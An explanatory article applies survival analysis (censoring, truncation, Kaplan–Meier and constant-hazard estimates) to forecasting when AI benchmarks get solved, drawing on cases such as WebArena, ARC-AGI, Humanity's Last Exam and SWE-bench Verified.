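# Unsolved and abandoned benchmarks in forecasts of AI capability

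## What does it mean for a benchmark to be censored?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Researchers run each new AI system on the same tasks, and the accumulated scores are one of the few long records of what AI could do and when. Forecasters use these records to estimate when AI will reach some further ability. But some benchmarks were still unsolved when the forecaster collected the data, so the forecaster knows only that they had not been solved by that date. Statisticians call such records censored. They have long dealt with the same problem in medicine and engineering, where a study can end before every patient has died or every machine has failed.

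WebArena, released in July 2023, is a censored benchmark. It sets an AI agent 812 tasks on websites for shopping, forums, content management, maps and software code. People who tried a sample of the tasks succeeded on 78.2% of them. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports what seems to be the highest score on the full set, 75.7%, for an agent built at the electronics company NEC. In October 2026, a public tracker run by Steel.dev, a tool vendor, had no entry above 74.3%. If solving WebArena means matching the human success rate on the full set, the time it takes is unknown but longer than three years. That is evidence against the claim that all such benchmarks are solved within two years.

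### Solved, saturated and retired

A benchmark is solved only relative to a threshold, which is a score or ability fixed in advance. The forecast concerns the first time any AI system reaches that threshold. WebArena shows why fixing it in advance matters. The human testers attempted only 179 of the 812 tasks, and their success rate was 78.2%. The NEC agent scored 80.4% on those 179 tasks, only about four tasks above the human rate, but on the full set it fell about 20 tasks short of 78.2%. WebArena therefore counts as solved if the threshold is applied to the human sample, but not if it is applied to all tasks. The sample makes for the fairer comparison, since people and agent faced the same tasks. But a forecaster who chooses between the two after seeing the scores is also deciding whether the benchmark counts as solved.

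A usable threshold must also specify the tasks, the scoring and the help allowed, as well as a number. Oyamada and colleagues had three annotators check every automatic verdict by hand, because WebArena's own scorer marked some failures as successes and some successes as failures. Their agent received only clarifications of the answer format, while the earlier systems in their comparison had hints about particular sites. The 74.3% on Steel.dev's tracker leaves out 13 tasks marked as not applicable; over all 812 tasks it would be 73.2%. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, similarly recommends defining the event, the time scale, the starting point and the set of cases in which the event can still happen. For benchmarks, the time to threshold is usually measured in months or years from release.

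A saturated benchmark no longer separates the best models, because their scores are all close to its ceiling. This is different from being solved, although people often use "saturated" to mean "solved". *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then computing exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

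That figure can include unsolved benchmarks, because the index ignores human performance and treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five weak models with similar low scores therefore also produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Conversely, a benchmark can still separate models after they pass the human level. The index also depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop large tests from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. Calculated this way, the five highest WebArena scores on Steel.dev's tracker give an index of about 0.68, almost "high", although no listed agent has matched the human rate. With all 812 tasks in the formula, the index is nearly zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of tasks across their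 whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class.

A benchmark is retired when people stop running it on new models or reporting the results. Vals AI, a company that tests models, archived its page for MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, after the leading models slightly passed the best human experts' score of 88.6%. MMMU had been solved by then, but other benchmarks are retired unsolved, and their time to threshold may never be known.

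### The survival function and the hazard

Write T for the time to threshold of a benchmark, in months from release. The survival function is the probability that the benchmark is still unsolved at time t:

S(t) = P(T > t) = 1 − F(t)

F(t) is the probability that some system has solved a benchmark by age t, and S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the probability that it is still unsolved. The density f(t) is the rate at which F(t) rises. The hazard, h(t) = f(t)/S(t), is the rate of solving among benchmarks still unsolved at age t. For example, if S(24) = 0.6, about 60 of 100 benchmarks are unsolved at 24 months. If systems solve three of those 60 in the following month, the density is about 0.03 a month and the hazard is 3/60, or 0.05 a month. Medical researchers use the same definitions for patients, for instance in *A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients*. The hazard is usually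 more useful for forecasting when an old benchmark will be solved, because we already know that the benchmark has lasted this long.

### Censored or missing altogether

A benchmark is right-censored if we know only that it had not been solved by the last observation. Let T be the time from release to solution and C the time from release to the last observation. For each benchmark, the forecaster observes the shorter of T and C, and a marker δ that is 1 if the benchmark was solved by then and 0 otherwise. If the threshold applies to the full set and the last observation is in October 2026, WebArena enters the data as 39 months with δ = 0.

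Computer scientists already treat their own programs this way. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, and some formulas would keep it busy for years, so experimenters stop it at a cutoff. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, handled the stopped runs as censored. So did *Too much information* (2022), which estimates the survival function with the Kaplan–Meier formula:

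Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all solving times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of benchmarks solved at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unsolved and under observation just before tᵢ. Suppose three of five benchmarks are solved at 10, 20 and 30 months, and the other two are unsolved when last observed at 15 and 40 months. The estimated probability that a benchmark is still unsolved drops to 4/5 at 10 months. At 20 months only three benchmarks remain under observation, so the estimate drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or about 0.53. At 30 months it halves to about 0.27. The benchmark last observed at 15 months is included in the denominator at 10 months but not at 20, and it is never counted as solved.

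The date of the last observation has to be the date when the information was true. GAIA, a benchmark of everyday questions that call for web browsing and other tools, appeared in November 2023 with a human score of 92%. An undated page by Steel.dev lists the best AI score as about 75%. In 2026, the software company CustomGPT.ai announced a score of 93.36% on the hidden test questions (*CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness*). Anyone who relied on the Steel.dev page and entered today's date as the last observation would list a solved benchmark as unsolved.

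Even the announcement does not date the event exactly. It shows that a system scored above 92% in June 2026, 31 months after release, but another system may have crossed the threshold earlier. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017), a survey of the field, lists interval censoring as one type of censoring, in which we know only that the event happened between two times a and b. The probability of this is S(a) − S(b), where S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t.

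Right truncation is a more serious defect. Here a case enters the data only if its event has already happened, so the unsolved benchmarks are invisible and the forecaster may not even know how many there are. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life*, a review for engineers, draws the contrast with machines: one that is still running when observation ends stays in the dataset with a known minimum life, while a truncated one is absent from it. (Absence can also arise at the other end. A record of power transformers that begins in 1980 has none that failed earlier, and statisticians correct for this by delayed entry, counting each case as at risk only from the date it comes under observation.)

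Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain the mechanism with COVID-19 deaths. In a sample of people who had died by 5 April 2020, anyone whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and anyone whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than five. The later group therefore shows shorter times from symptoms to death, even if the disease kills no faster.

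Lists of beaten benchmarks are truncated because they leave out benchmarks that haven't been beaten yet. The website Live in the Future lists the launch and saturation dates of six benchmarks. The image test ImageNet lasted about eight years, while the programming test SWE-bench Verified, launched in 2024, lasted about a year and a half. The newest benchmark on the list lasted the shortest time. Benchmarks may be falling faster now, but truncation would produce that pattern by itself, because a list made in 2026 can include a 2024 benchmark only if it was beaten quickly.

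The correction is to divide. If a benchmark could have entered the list only by being solved within τ months, the probability density for its observed time t is

f(t)/F(τ), for t ≤ τ

Even with this correction, the data cannot show what share of all waiting times are longer than the largest τ in the list, as Seaman and colleagues point out. A curve may fit every solved benchmark perfectly and still leave that share unknown.

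### The censored likelihood

With the unsolved benchmarks in hand, a forecaster can do better. Suppose the forecaster proposes a family of curves for T and wants the one that suits the data best. The usual criterion is the likelihood, the probability (or density) that a given curve assigns to everything observed. Each benchmark supplies one factor. If a system solved it at t months, the factor is the density f(t). If it was unsolved when last seen at t months, what the forecaster observed is "T is greater than t", and the probability of that is S(t). Multiplying the factors gives the formula that *On Cox proportional hazards model performance under different sampling schemes* states for censored data in general:

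L = ∏ f(tᵢ)^δᵢ × S(tᵢ)^(1−δᵢ)

The exponents select the density when δ = 1 and the survival function when δ = 0. The product assumes that the cases are independent and that observation ended for reasons unrelated to T. The second assumption holds if the whole study closes on one date, but not if people give up on a benchmark because progress has stalled.

The simplest curve has a constant hazard λ. Then f(t) = λe^(−λt) and S(t) = e^(−λt), and the likelihood is largest when λ equals the number of solved benchmarks divided by the total months of observation across solved and unsolved benchmarks. The estimated mean waiting time is 1/λ. WebArena and GAIA provide figures for trying this estimate, as does *WebArena-Pro* (November 2026), a successor on which the best agents succeed at 62.3% of tasks.

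| Benchmark and threshold | Months observed | Solved? | Factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 92% | 31 | yes | f(31) |
| WebArena, 78.2% of all 812 tasks | 39 | no | S(39) |
| WebArena, 78.2% of the 179 human-tested tasks | 34 | yes | f(34) |
| WebArena-Pro, any threshold above 62.3% | under 1 | no | S(t) with t near 0, so almost 1 |

This example treats GAIA's 31 months as exact. If WebArena's threshold applies to the full set, there are 70 months of observation and one solved benchmark, so the estimated mean wait is 70 months. Excluding WebArena because it has no solution date would give 31 months. If the threshold applies to the 179 tasks instead, there are 65 months and two solved benchmarks, so the estimate is 32.5 months. WebArena-Pro has little effect on any of these estimates, because a new benchmark survives its first weeks under every plausible curve. A handful of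 benchmarks is far too few for a real forecast, and a constant hazard is a crude assumption. Still, choosing between two reasonable definitions of "solved" more than halves the estimate, and later statistical analysis can't correct for that.

### Where censoring enters a forecast

Some forecasts average past waiting times. Live in the Future takes the median life of its post-2020 benchmarks, about two years, and applies it to a benchmark launched in January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, makes a similar but looser observation that tests meant to stay hard for years are saturated in months. In these forecasts, the censored quantity is the waiting time. Benchmarks that are still unsolved tend to be the ones that take longest, so an average that omits them puts the estimated date too early.

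Other forecasts extend a trend in scores. The best-known series comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have been timed completing. For each AI model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR then fits an exponential trend to the horizons of successive models, which a forecaster can extend to estimate when the horizon will reach a given length. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It suggests that, at the faster rate, artificial general intelligence is a median of three years away, though it also expects the pace to slow. Such forecasts depend heavily on the slope,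 since a thousandfold rise takes three years at the faster rate and a little over six at the slower one.

Censoring can affect a score trend even though the trend counts partial scores and doesn't need solved benchmarks, because scores have a ceiling. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability, and a stronger successor gets almost the same score. Progress then looks slower than it is, which pushes the forecast date later. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, which examines four measures of progress, identifies the shortage of benchmarks that span a wide enough range of models as the limit on its analysis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) responds to the same shortage by estimating model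 ability and benchmark difficulty on a common scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

Censoring can also affect the difficulty ratings of tasks. For most of its tasks, METR averages the completion times of the people who succeeded. If someone gives up after eight hours, the task would have taken them longer than eight hours. Their time is right-censored, and the average leaves it out. This underestimates the length of the task and the horizon of any model that can do it. If people give up mostly on long tasks, the underestimate is largest for the newest models, and the fitted trend rises too slowly.

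## How do benchmarks drop out of the record before they are solved?

A benchmark stays in the record only while people run it on new models and publish the scores. Some benchmarks never attract enough attention for that. Developers stop reporting others once their models do well on them. Testers also replace benchmarks with harder versions, correct them after finding errors, or withdraw them because models saw the answers in training. If any of this happens before a system reaches the threshold, the forecaster has only a best score that nobody is trying to beat. The benchmark is then right-censored at the date of the last serious attempt, which may be years before the forecaster looks it up.

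### Benchmarks that few people ran

Many benchmarks have few recorded results. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covered 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks with at least one reported score, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published AI results. Only 1,935, or 51%, had results at three or more dates. Attention was also uneven. Among language datasets whose first results came in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together.

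A benchmark that fails to catch on usually has no exit date, because nobody announces the failure. Forecasters can therefore easily enter the wrong observation time. Suppose a benchmark came out in January 2018, one team scored 40% on it that June, and nobody tried again. A forecaster collecting data in mid-2022 might record it as unsolved after 54 months, although it was only known to be unsolved after five. Entering 54 would make benchmarks look harder than they are, since much better models from later years might have solved this one easily.

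Ott and colleagues also sorted benchmarks by how their best scores changed over time. They kept only those with at least five successive best scores spread over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, about 17% of the total. This rule excludes neglected benchmarks, the newest ones, and any that were solved too quickly to have five successive records. The remaining curves therefore come from popular benchmarks that took a while to beat, and their typical shape or duration can't be assumed to hold for the rest.

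In the same study, Ott and colleagues label a benchmark "disbanded" from the year after which it has no further results. The number of disbanded benchmarks is highest in 2021, but they acknowledge that this is probably due in part to the data ending in mid-2022. A benchmark whose next result came after the cutoff looks the same as an abandoned one. They list three possible reasons for a clearly flat curve: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the benchmark's ceiling. Forecasters often can't tell which it was from the scores alone.

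### Benchmarks that developers and testers drop

Developers also stop reporting scores on popular benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models up to late August 2025, on 52 benchmarks in all. They found that once a developer's models score highly on a benchmark, its later reports tend to use that benchmark less or leave it out. This is a problem for forecasters only if the score is still below their threshold for counting the benchmark as solved. For example, if the threshold is 95% and developers stop reporting the benchmark at 88%, it leaves their reports unsolved.

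Deveci and Ataman set one threshold for everything, 80% accuracy. Models from at least one of the three developers had passed it on 27 benchmarks, and on the other 25 none had. Fifteen of those 25 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. The two older ones were ActivityNet (2015) and EgoSchema (2023), which both test the understanding of video. Combining these figures with the release years in the paper's list of benchmarks gives the share past 80% at each age:

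| Release year | Age in August 2025 | Benchmarks | Past 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at most 8 months | 18 | 3 |
| 2024 | about 8 to 20 months | 16 | 8 |
| 2015 to 2023 | at least 20 months | 18 | 16 |

Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had surpassed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but by their own counts models had surpassed 24 of 34 (71%), and only half of those from 2024. Most of the unsolved benchmarks are new. That would be expected even if benchmarks were not being solved any faster than before, since models had had less time to solve the new ones. Taken at face value, the table suggests that models pass 80% on about half of benchmarks between eight and 20 months after release.

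That is probably too fast for benchmarks in general, because a benchmark enters this sample only if at least one of the three developers chooses it for a public report. A developer has little reason to publicise a test on which its models score close to zero. The sample also excludes benchmarks that only other developers or academics use. Deveci and Ataman identified more than two hundred of these but left them out to keep the study manageable.

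Independent testers also drop benchmarks, usually for a stated reason. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index and changes the selection every few months. Version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, as VentureBeat reported. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of work on a computer's command line, with Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also replaced a telecoms customer-service test with a banking one. It wanted harder tasks that would better separate the leading models. The current index already includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

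Testers can replace a benchmark because the best models score about the same on it, whether those scores are near 95% or 75%. A forecaster who takes scores only from the index therefore loses track of some benchmarks before they are solved.

### Replaced by a harder version: ARC-AGI

A benchmark's record can continue after the benchmark is replaced. ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The first version, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids, and a second version followed in 2025. In the third, released in March 2026, the AI has to explore small game-like environments and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, describes version 2 as almost saturated by then. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every leading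 model tested at launch scored below 1% on version 3. Treating ARC-AGI scores as one continuous series would wrongly suggest that AI lost nearly all its reasoning ability in March 2026.

ARC Prize kept testing new models on the old versions of its benchmark, so each version has its own history. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best score on version 2 rose from 89.2% to 95.8% between June and November 2026. GPT-6 was the first model in those entries to reach 95%, in September. At a threshold of 95%, version 2 was solved about six months after its successor appeared. If ARC Prize had stopped testing version 2 in March, the data would still list it as unsolved and would not show how much longer it had lasted.

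Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on the test setup. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the test with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older context. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that using the same setup for everyone keeps the comparison fair. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

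If the threshold is 90% and any setup counts, version 3 was solved between five and six months after release. If only the standard setup counts, GPT-6 Astra left it unsolved. For a forecast of what AI systems can do, the adapter score seems the better choice, since people can use the model in that form. But a forecaster who wants to compare developers under equal conditions has good reason to prefer the standard one. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. "Solves" would have been the better word, since the best score from any other company on ARC Prize's list was then 35%. (The others caught up quickly: by mid-November, five entries had scores above 97%.)

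### Corrected after errors: Humanity's Last Exam

Developers often edit a benchmark after releasing it. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, who hoped it would be the last broad, closed-ended academic test anyone would need. An early version of the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* describes 3,000 questions, and a preview by Scale Labs describes 2,700. On 3 April 2025 the organisers fixed the number at 2,500, after removing questions that had reported errors or that a web search could answer. Scale AI moved the older version of the benchmark to a separate "Legacy" listing. The version of the paper by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describes the 2,500 questions.

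These two kinds of correction push scores in opposite directions. If 10% of a test's questions had wrong official answers, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 90% and miss a threshold of 95%. Removing those questions makes the threshold attainable. Removing questions that are easy to look up makes the test harder, at least for models with web access. Without scores for the same models on both versions, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

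A more drastic revision came in 2026 with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis still used the original exam in version 4.3 of its index and switched to HLE-Diamond with version 5 in October. Anthropic still reported a score on the original when it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, giving the model's result as 74.2% with tools. If the threshold for solving Humanity's Last Exam is 80%, the exam left the index before any known system had solved it, though developers still report scores on it.

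HLE-Diamond is best treated as a new benchmark with its own release date, not as a continuation of the old series. The question sets differ, and Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools, while the 74.2% comes from a model that had tools. If HLE-Diamond's questions are a selection from the original, though, the two waiting times are closely related, and counting them as independent cases would overstate the evidence.

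Benchmarks often keep their names after smaller corrections. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests, and scores rose slightly although the models had not changed. Such an update can push a model past a threshold it had narrowly missed. Many benchmarks need corrections. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, unclear instructions or leaked questions, in 40 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied. METR has also changed its task suite, which affected its time horizons.

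### Withdrawn as contaminated: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of a developer dropping a benchmark it had helped create. In the original SWE-bench, from 2023, a model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. It passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see. Many of the tests turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. OpenAI released these in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* and stopped reporting scores on them eighteen months later.

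OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way, for example with a function name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the report didn't specify.

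OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. If no one could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be about 83.6%, only three points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is rough, because some of the 82 may just be very difficult, and the problems OpenAI didn't audit may include more faulty ones. Still, much of the slowdown could come from the tests rather than the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contain errors, which now looks too low.

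The second reason for the withdrawal was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on some of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem to test what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required. This is good evidence that memorization helped, but the investigation doesn't show how many points of the 80.9% came from it.

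Faulty tests delay the date on which models reach a given score, while contamination brings it forward. If the threshold for solving a benchmark is 80%, SWE-bench Verified was solved within 18 months, possibly with help from contamination. If it is 90%, the benchmark was still unsolved when OpenAI withdrew, and a model might only be able to reach that score by remembering what the faulty tests expect. Either date would then be weak evidence of when AI became able to fix 80% or 90% of such bugs.

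OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but has kept its results available, using the 484 problems that run reliably on its computers. On 12 February 2026, less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on the problems and retested key models, whose scores improved significantly. A forecaster who combined the older and newer results would mistake the gains from the upgrade for progress in the models.

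Akhtar and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether keeping a benchmark's questions secret prevents this. They found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Saturation also doesn't measure contamination.

### What a snapshot can show

The 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had avoided most of these ways of dropping out. They searched 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They then required each benchmark to appear in at least five reports, which excludes any that developers tried in two or three reports and then abandoned, along with many recent ones. They also excluded benchmarks with unclear scoring or no up-to-date leaderboard. The leaderboard rule removed BIG-Bench, a large collection of language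 tasks. Another rule limited the sample to text, which excludes ActivityNet and EgoSchema, the two older benchmarks on which no model in Deveci and Ataman's data had scored above 80%.

Akhtar and colleagues then added benchmarks by hand to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The resulting sample is useful for comparing designs, but it isn't random, so the finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated can't be generalized to all benchmarks, least of all to abandoned ones.

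In their saturation index, exp(−R²), R is the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, measured in standard errors. For a test with n questions, one standard error is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The standard error was about 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and the index 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 11.4 points and the standard error 9.3, so the index was only 0.22. LiveBench, whose makers regularly renew its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99, even higher than MATH-500's, because its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other. All five scored around 79%, so Akhtar and colleagues interpret the high index as stagnation rather than mastery of the tasks.

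The difference matters because stagnation can end. If a new model scored 95% on LiveBench while the others stayed where they were, the gap between first and fifth would grow to about 17 points, and the index would drop from 0.99 to about 0.02. A single new result can therefore move a benchmark from very highly saturated to unsaturated. Of the 1,079 series of best scores that Ott and colleagues classified, 241 (22%) belonged to a group that stayed nearly flat and then rose sharply.

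Akhtar and colleagues recorded each benchmark's state only once, so even if saturation were permanent, their data would not show how long any benchmark took to saturate. A benchmark found saturated at 60 months might have reached that state after 12 months or after 59. Under the assumption of permanence, a benchmark of age a is saturated with probability F(a) and unsaturated with probability S(a). Statisticians call such observations current status data, an extreme form of interval censoring. A forecaster could still estimate the survival curve from enough benchmarks of different ages, provided that old and new benchmarks were otherwise alike.

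In this sample, the share of benchmarks that were highly saturated varied surprisingly little with age. It was 42.9% for those released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% for those more than 60 months old, and the trend across ages wasn't statistically significant. In their first years, the older benchmarks were used to test much weaker models, and some that saturated early had probably disappeared from developers' reports before the study began. The figures could therefore mislead if read as a survival curve, which would suggest that many benchmarks saturate within two years and few of the rest do so in the next three.

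Saturation can also reverse. A benchmark that is unsaturated today may have been saturated last year, so its first saturation may not be still to come, and S(a) is the wrong probability to use. A solved benchmark, by contrast, stays solved because the threshold is fixed and a later model can't undo the earlier result. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their snapshot can't distinguish lasting saturation from a temporary plateau, and they call for leaderboard data that track benchmarks continuously.

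ARC-AGI has already gone through several of these states. Akhtar and colleagues give version 1 as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end, and in their 2026 paper they list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. By late November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's table were tied at 98.5% on version 1. The gap between first and fifth place is therefore zero, and the index is at its maximum of 1.

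## What happens to the estimate if unsolved benchmarks are left out?

Leaving out unsolved benchmarks makes the estimated time to threshold too short. In an invented example, AI systems have solved five of ten benchmarks, after 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 years. The other five are still unsolved at ages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A forecaster wants the median time to threshold, the age by which systems have solved half of such benchmarks.

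### Four estimates from ten benchmarks

The quickest method is to drop the unsolved benchmarks and take the median of the rest, which is two years. This discards half of the data, and the discarded half is not a random sample. One of the dropped benchmarks has already lasted five years, longer than any of the solved ones, but it has no effect on the estimate.

Another shortcut is to treat the unsolved benchmarks as if systems had solved them on the day the forecaster collected the data. The ten times are then 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the median is 2.25 years. This reduces the error a little because the old benchmarks now count as long-lasting. But five of the ten times are shorter than the real waiting times, so the estimate still tends to be too low.

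The next table applies the Kaplan–Meier formula to the same ten benchmarks. By convention, a benchmark last seen unsolved at exactly one year still counts in the one-year row.

| Years since release | Unsolved and under observation just before | Solved at that age | Estimated share still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.675 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.54 |
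| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.405 |

At 2.5 years, for example, 0.675 becomes 0.675 × 4/5, or 0.54. The curve first drops below one half at 3 years, which is the estimated median. After that it stays at 0.405, because systems solved none of the benchmarks with longer records. Since the curve never reaches zero, the mean cannot be estimated from these data.

Assuming a constant hazard gives a slightly longer time. The ten benchmarks were unsolved and under observation for a total of 25 years (10 for the five that systems solved and 15 for the other five). The estimated hazard is therefore 5/25, or 0.2 a year, which gives a mean wait of 5 years and a median of ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5 years.

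Leaving out the unsolved benchmarks raises the estimated hazard from 0.2 to 0.5 per year, because it drops the 15 years in which no system succeeded and leaves five solutions in 10 years of observation. Counting the unsolved benchmarks as solved keeps all 25 years but adds five solutions that never happened, which doubles the hazard to 0.4.

For a benchmark released at the end of 2026, leaving out unsolved benchmarks puts the median solution date at the end of 2028, while the constant-hazard fit puts it in mid-2030. The two-year median is no use for the benchmark that has already gone unsolved for five years. The constant-hazard fit gives that benchmark a median of another 3.5 years, assuming that it is no harder than the rest and that some system will eventually solve it.

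Ten benchmarks are too few for any of these estimates to be precise. A 95% interval for the constant-hazard median runs from about 1.5 to 11 years, which includes the crudest method's estimate of 2 years. More data would reduce the imprecision but wouldn't correct the error in the shortcuts. With 1,000 benchmarks in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to a few months either side of 3.5 years, and the shortcuts would still give 2 and 2.25 years.

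### Evidence from algorithm run times

Nobody can check these methods on benchmarks that are still unsolved, because the true waiting times aren't known yet. Computer programs make a better test because an experimenter can let every run finish, hide the long running times, and see how well each method predicts them.

In *SATzilla-07*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues did this with a SAT solver. The formulas it had to satisfy encoded puzzles about completing a partly filled grid so that no symbol repeats in any row or column. They chose puzzles that the solver could always finish, then treated every run longer than about a third of a second as if they had stopped it there. They trained a model to predict run times from features of the puzzle, handling the stopped runs in three ways. The errors below are for puzzles that actually took longer than the cutoff.

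| Treatment of the stopped runs | Error (log₁₀ seconds) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.713 | about 52 |
| Counted as finished at the cutoff | 0.883 | about 8 |
| Modelled as censored | 0.608 | about 4 |

Dropping the stopped runs was by far the worst choice, because it left no hard puzzles in the model's data. Counting them as finished indicated that these puzzles were hard, but not how hard. Even the censored model was often off by a factor of four, and its predictions became much noisier for puzzles that took more than about three times the cutoff.

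The censored model used a method by the statisticians Schmee and Hahn, which fills in the missing times and then corrects them. For the ten benchmarks, the method first counts the unsolved ones as solved today, which gives a mean wait of 2.5 years. Under a constant hazard, the expected remaining wait for an unsolved benchmark equals the mean wait, however old the benchmark is. The method therefore adds 2.5 years to each of the five unsolved ages and averages all ten times again, which raises the mean to 3.75 years. Adding 3.75 years instead of 2.5 raises it to 4.375, and further rounds bring it to 5 years, which equals the combined wait of 25 years divided by the five solutions.

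This experiment is good evidence about the direction of the errors, but the factors don't carry over to benchmarks. The model predicted individual puzzles, while the forecaster wants a median for a whole group. The experimenters also chose the cutoff themselves, so it didn't depend on how hard a particular puzzle was, whereas a benchmark's difficulty may affect when people abandon it.

In their later paper on SATzilla, Xu and colleagues still used both shortcuts for other purposes. They dropped every formula that none of their seven solvers finished within 1,200 seconds, about 32% of the 4,811 they had collected. That does little harm when picking the fastest solver, because all seven fail on those formulas, but it would be a serious omission in an estimate of how long such formulas take. They also counted unfinished runs as 1,200 seconds when averaging run times. The best single solver averaged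 394 seconds and finished 73% of the remaining formulas, so about 320 of the 394 seconds came from unfinished runs. A longer cutoff would have raised the average even with the same solver.

Some researchers try to avoid this underestimate by assigning a penalty value to each unfinished case. *Run2Survive* (2020), a paper on choosing between algorithms, describes ten times the cutoff as a common choice, and notes that over 70% of the run times are censored in some standard datasets. For the ten benchmarks, multiplying the age of each unsolved one by ten would give a median of 6.5 years and a mean of 16. These figures have little to do with the evidence, since multiplying by five or twenty would give different ones.

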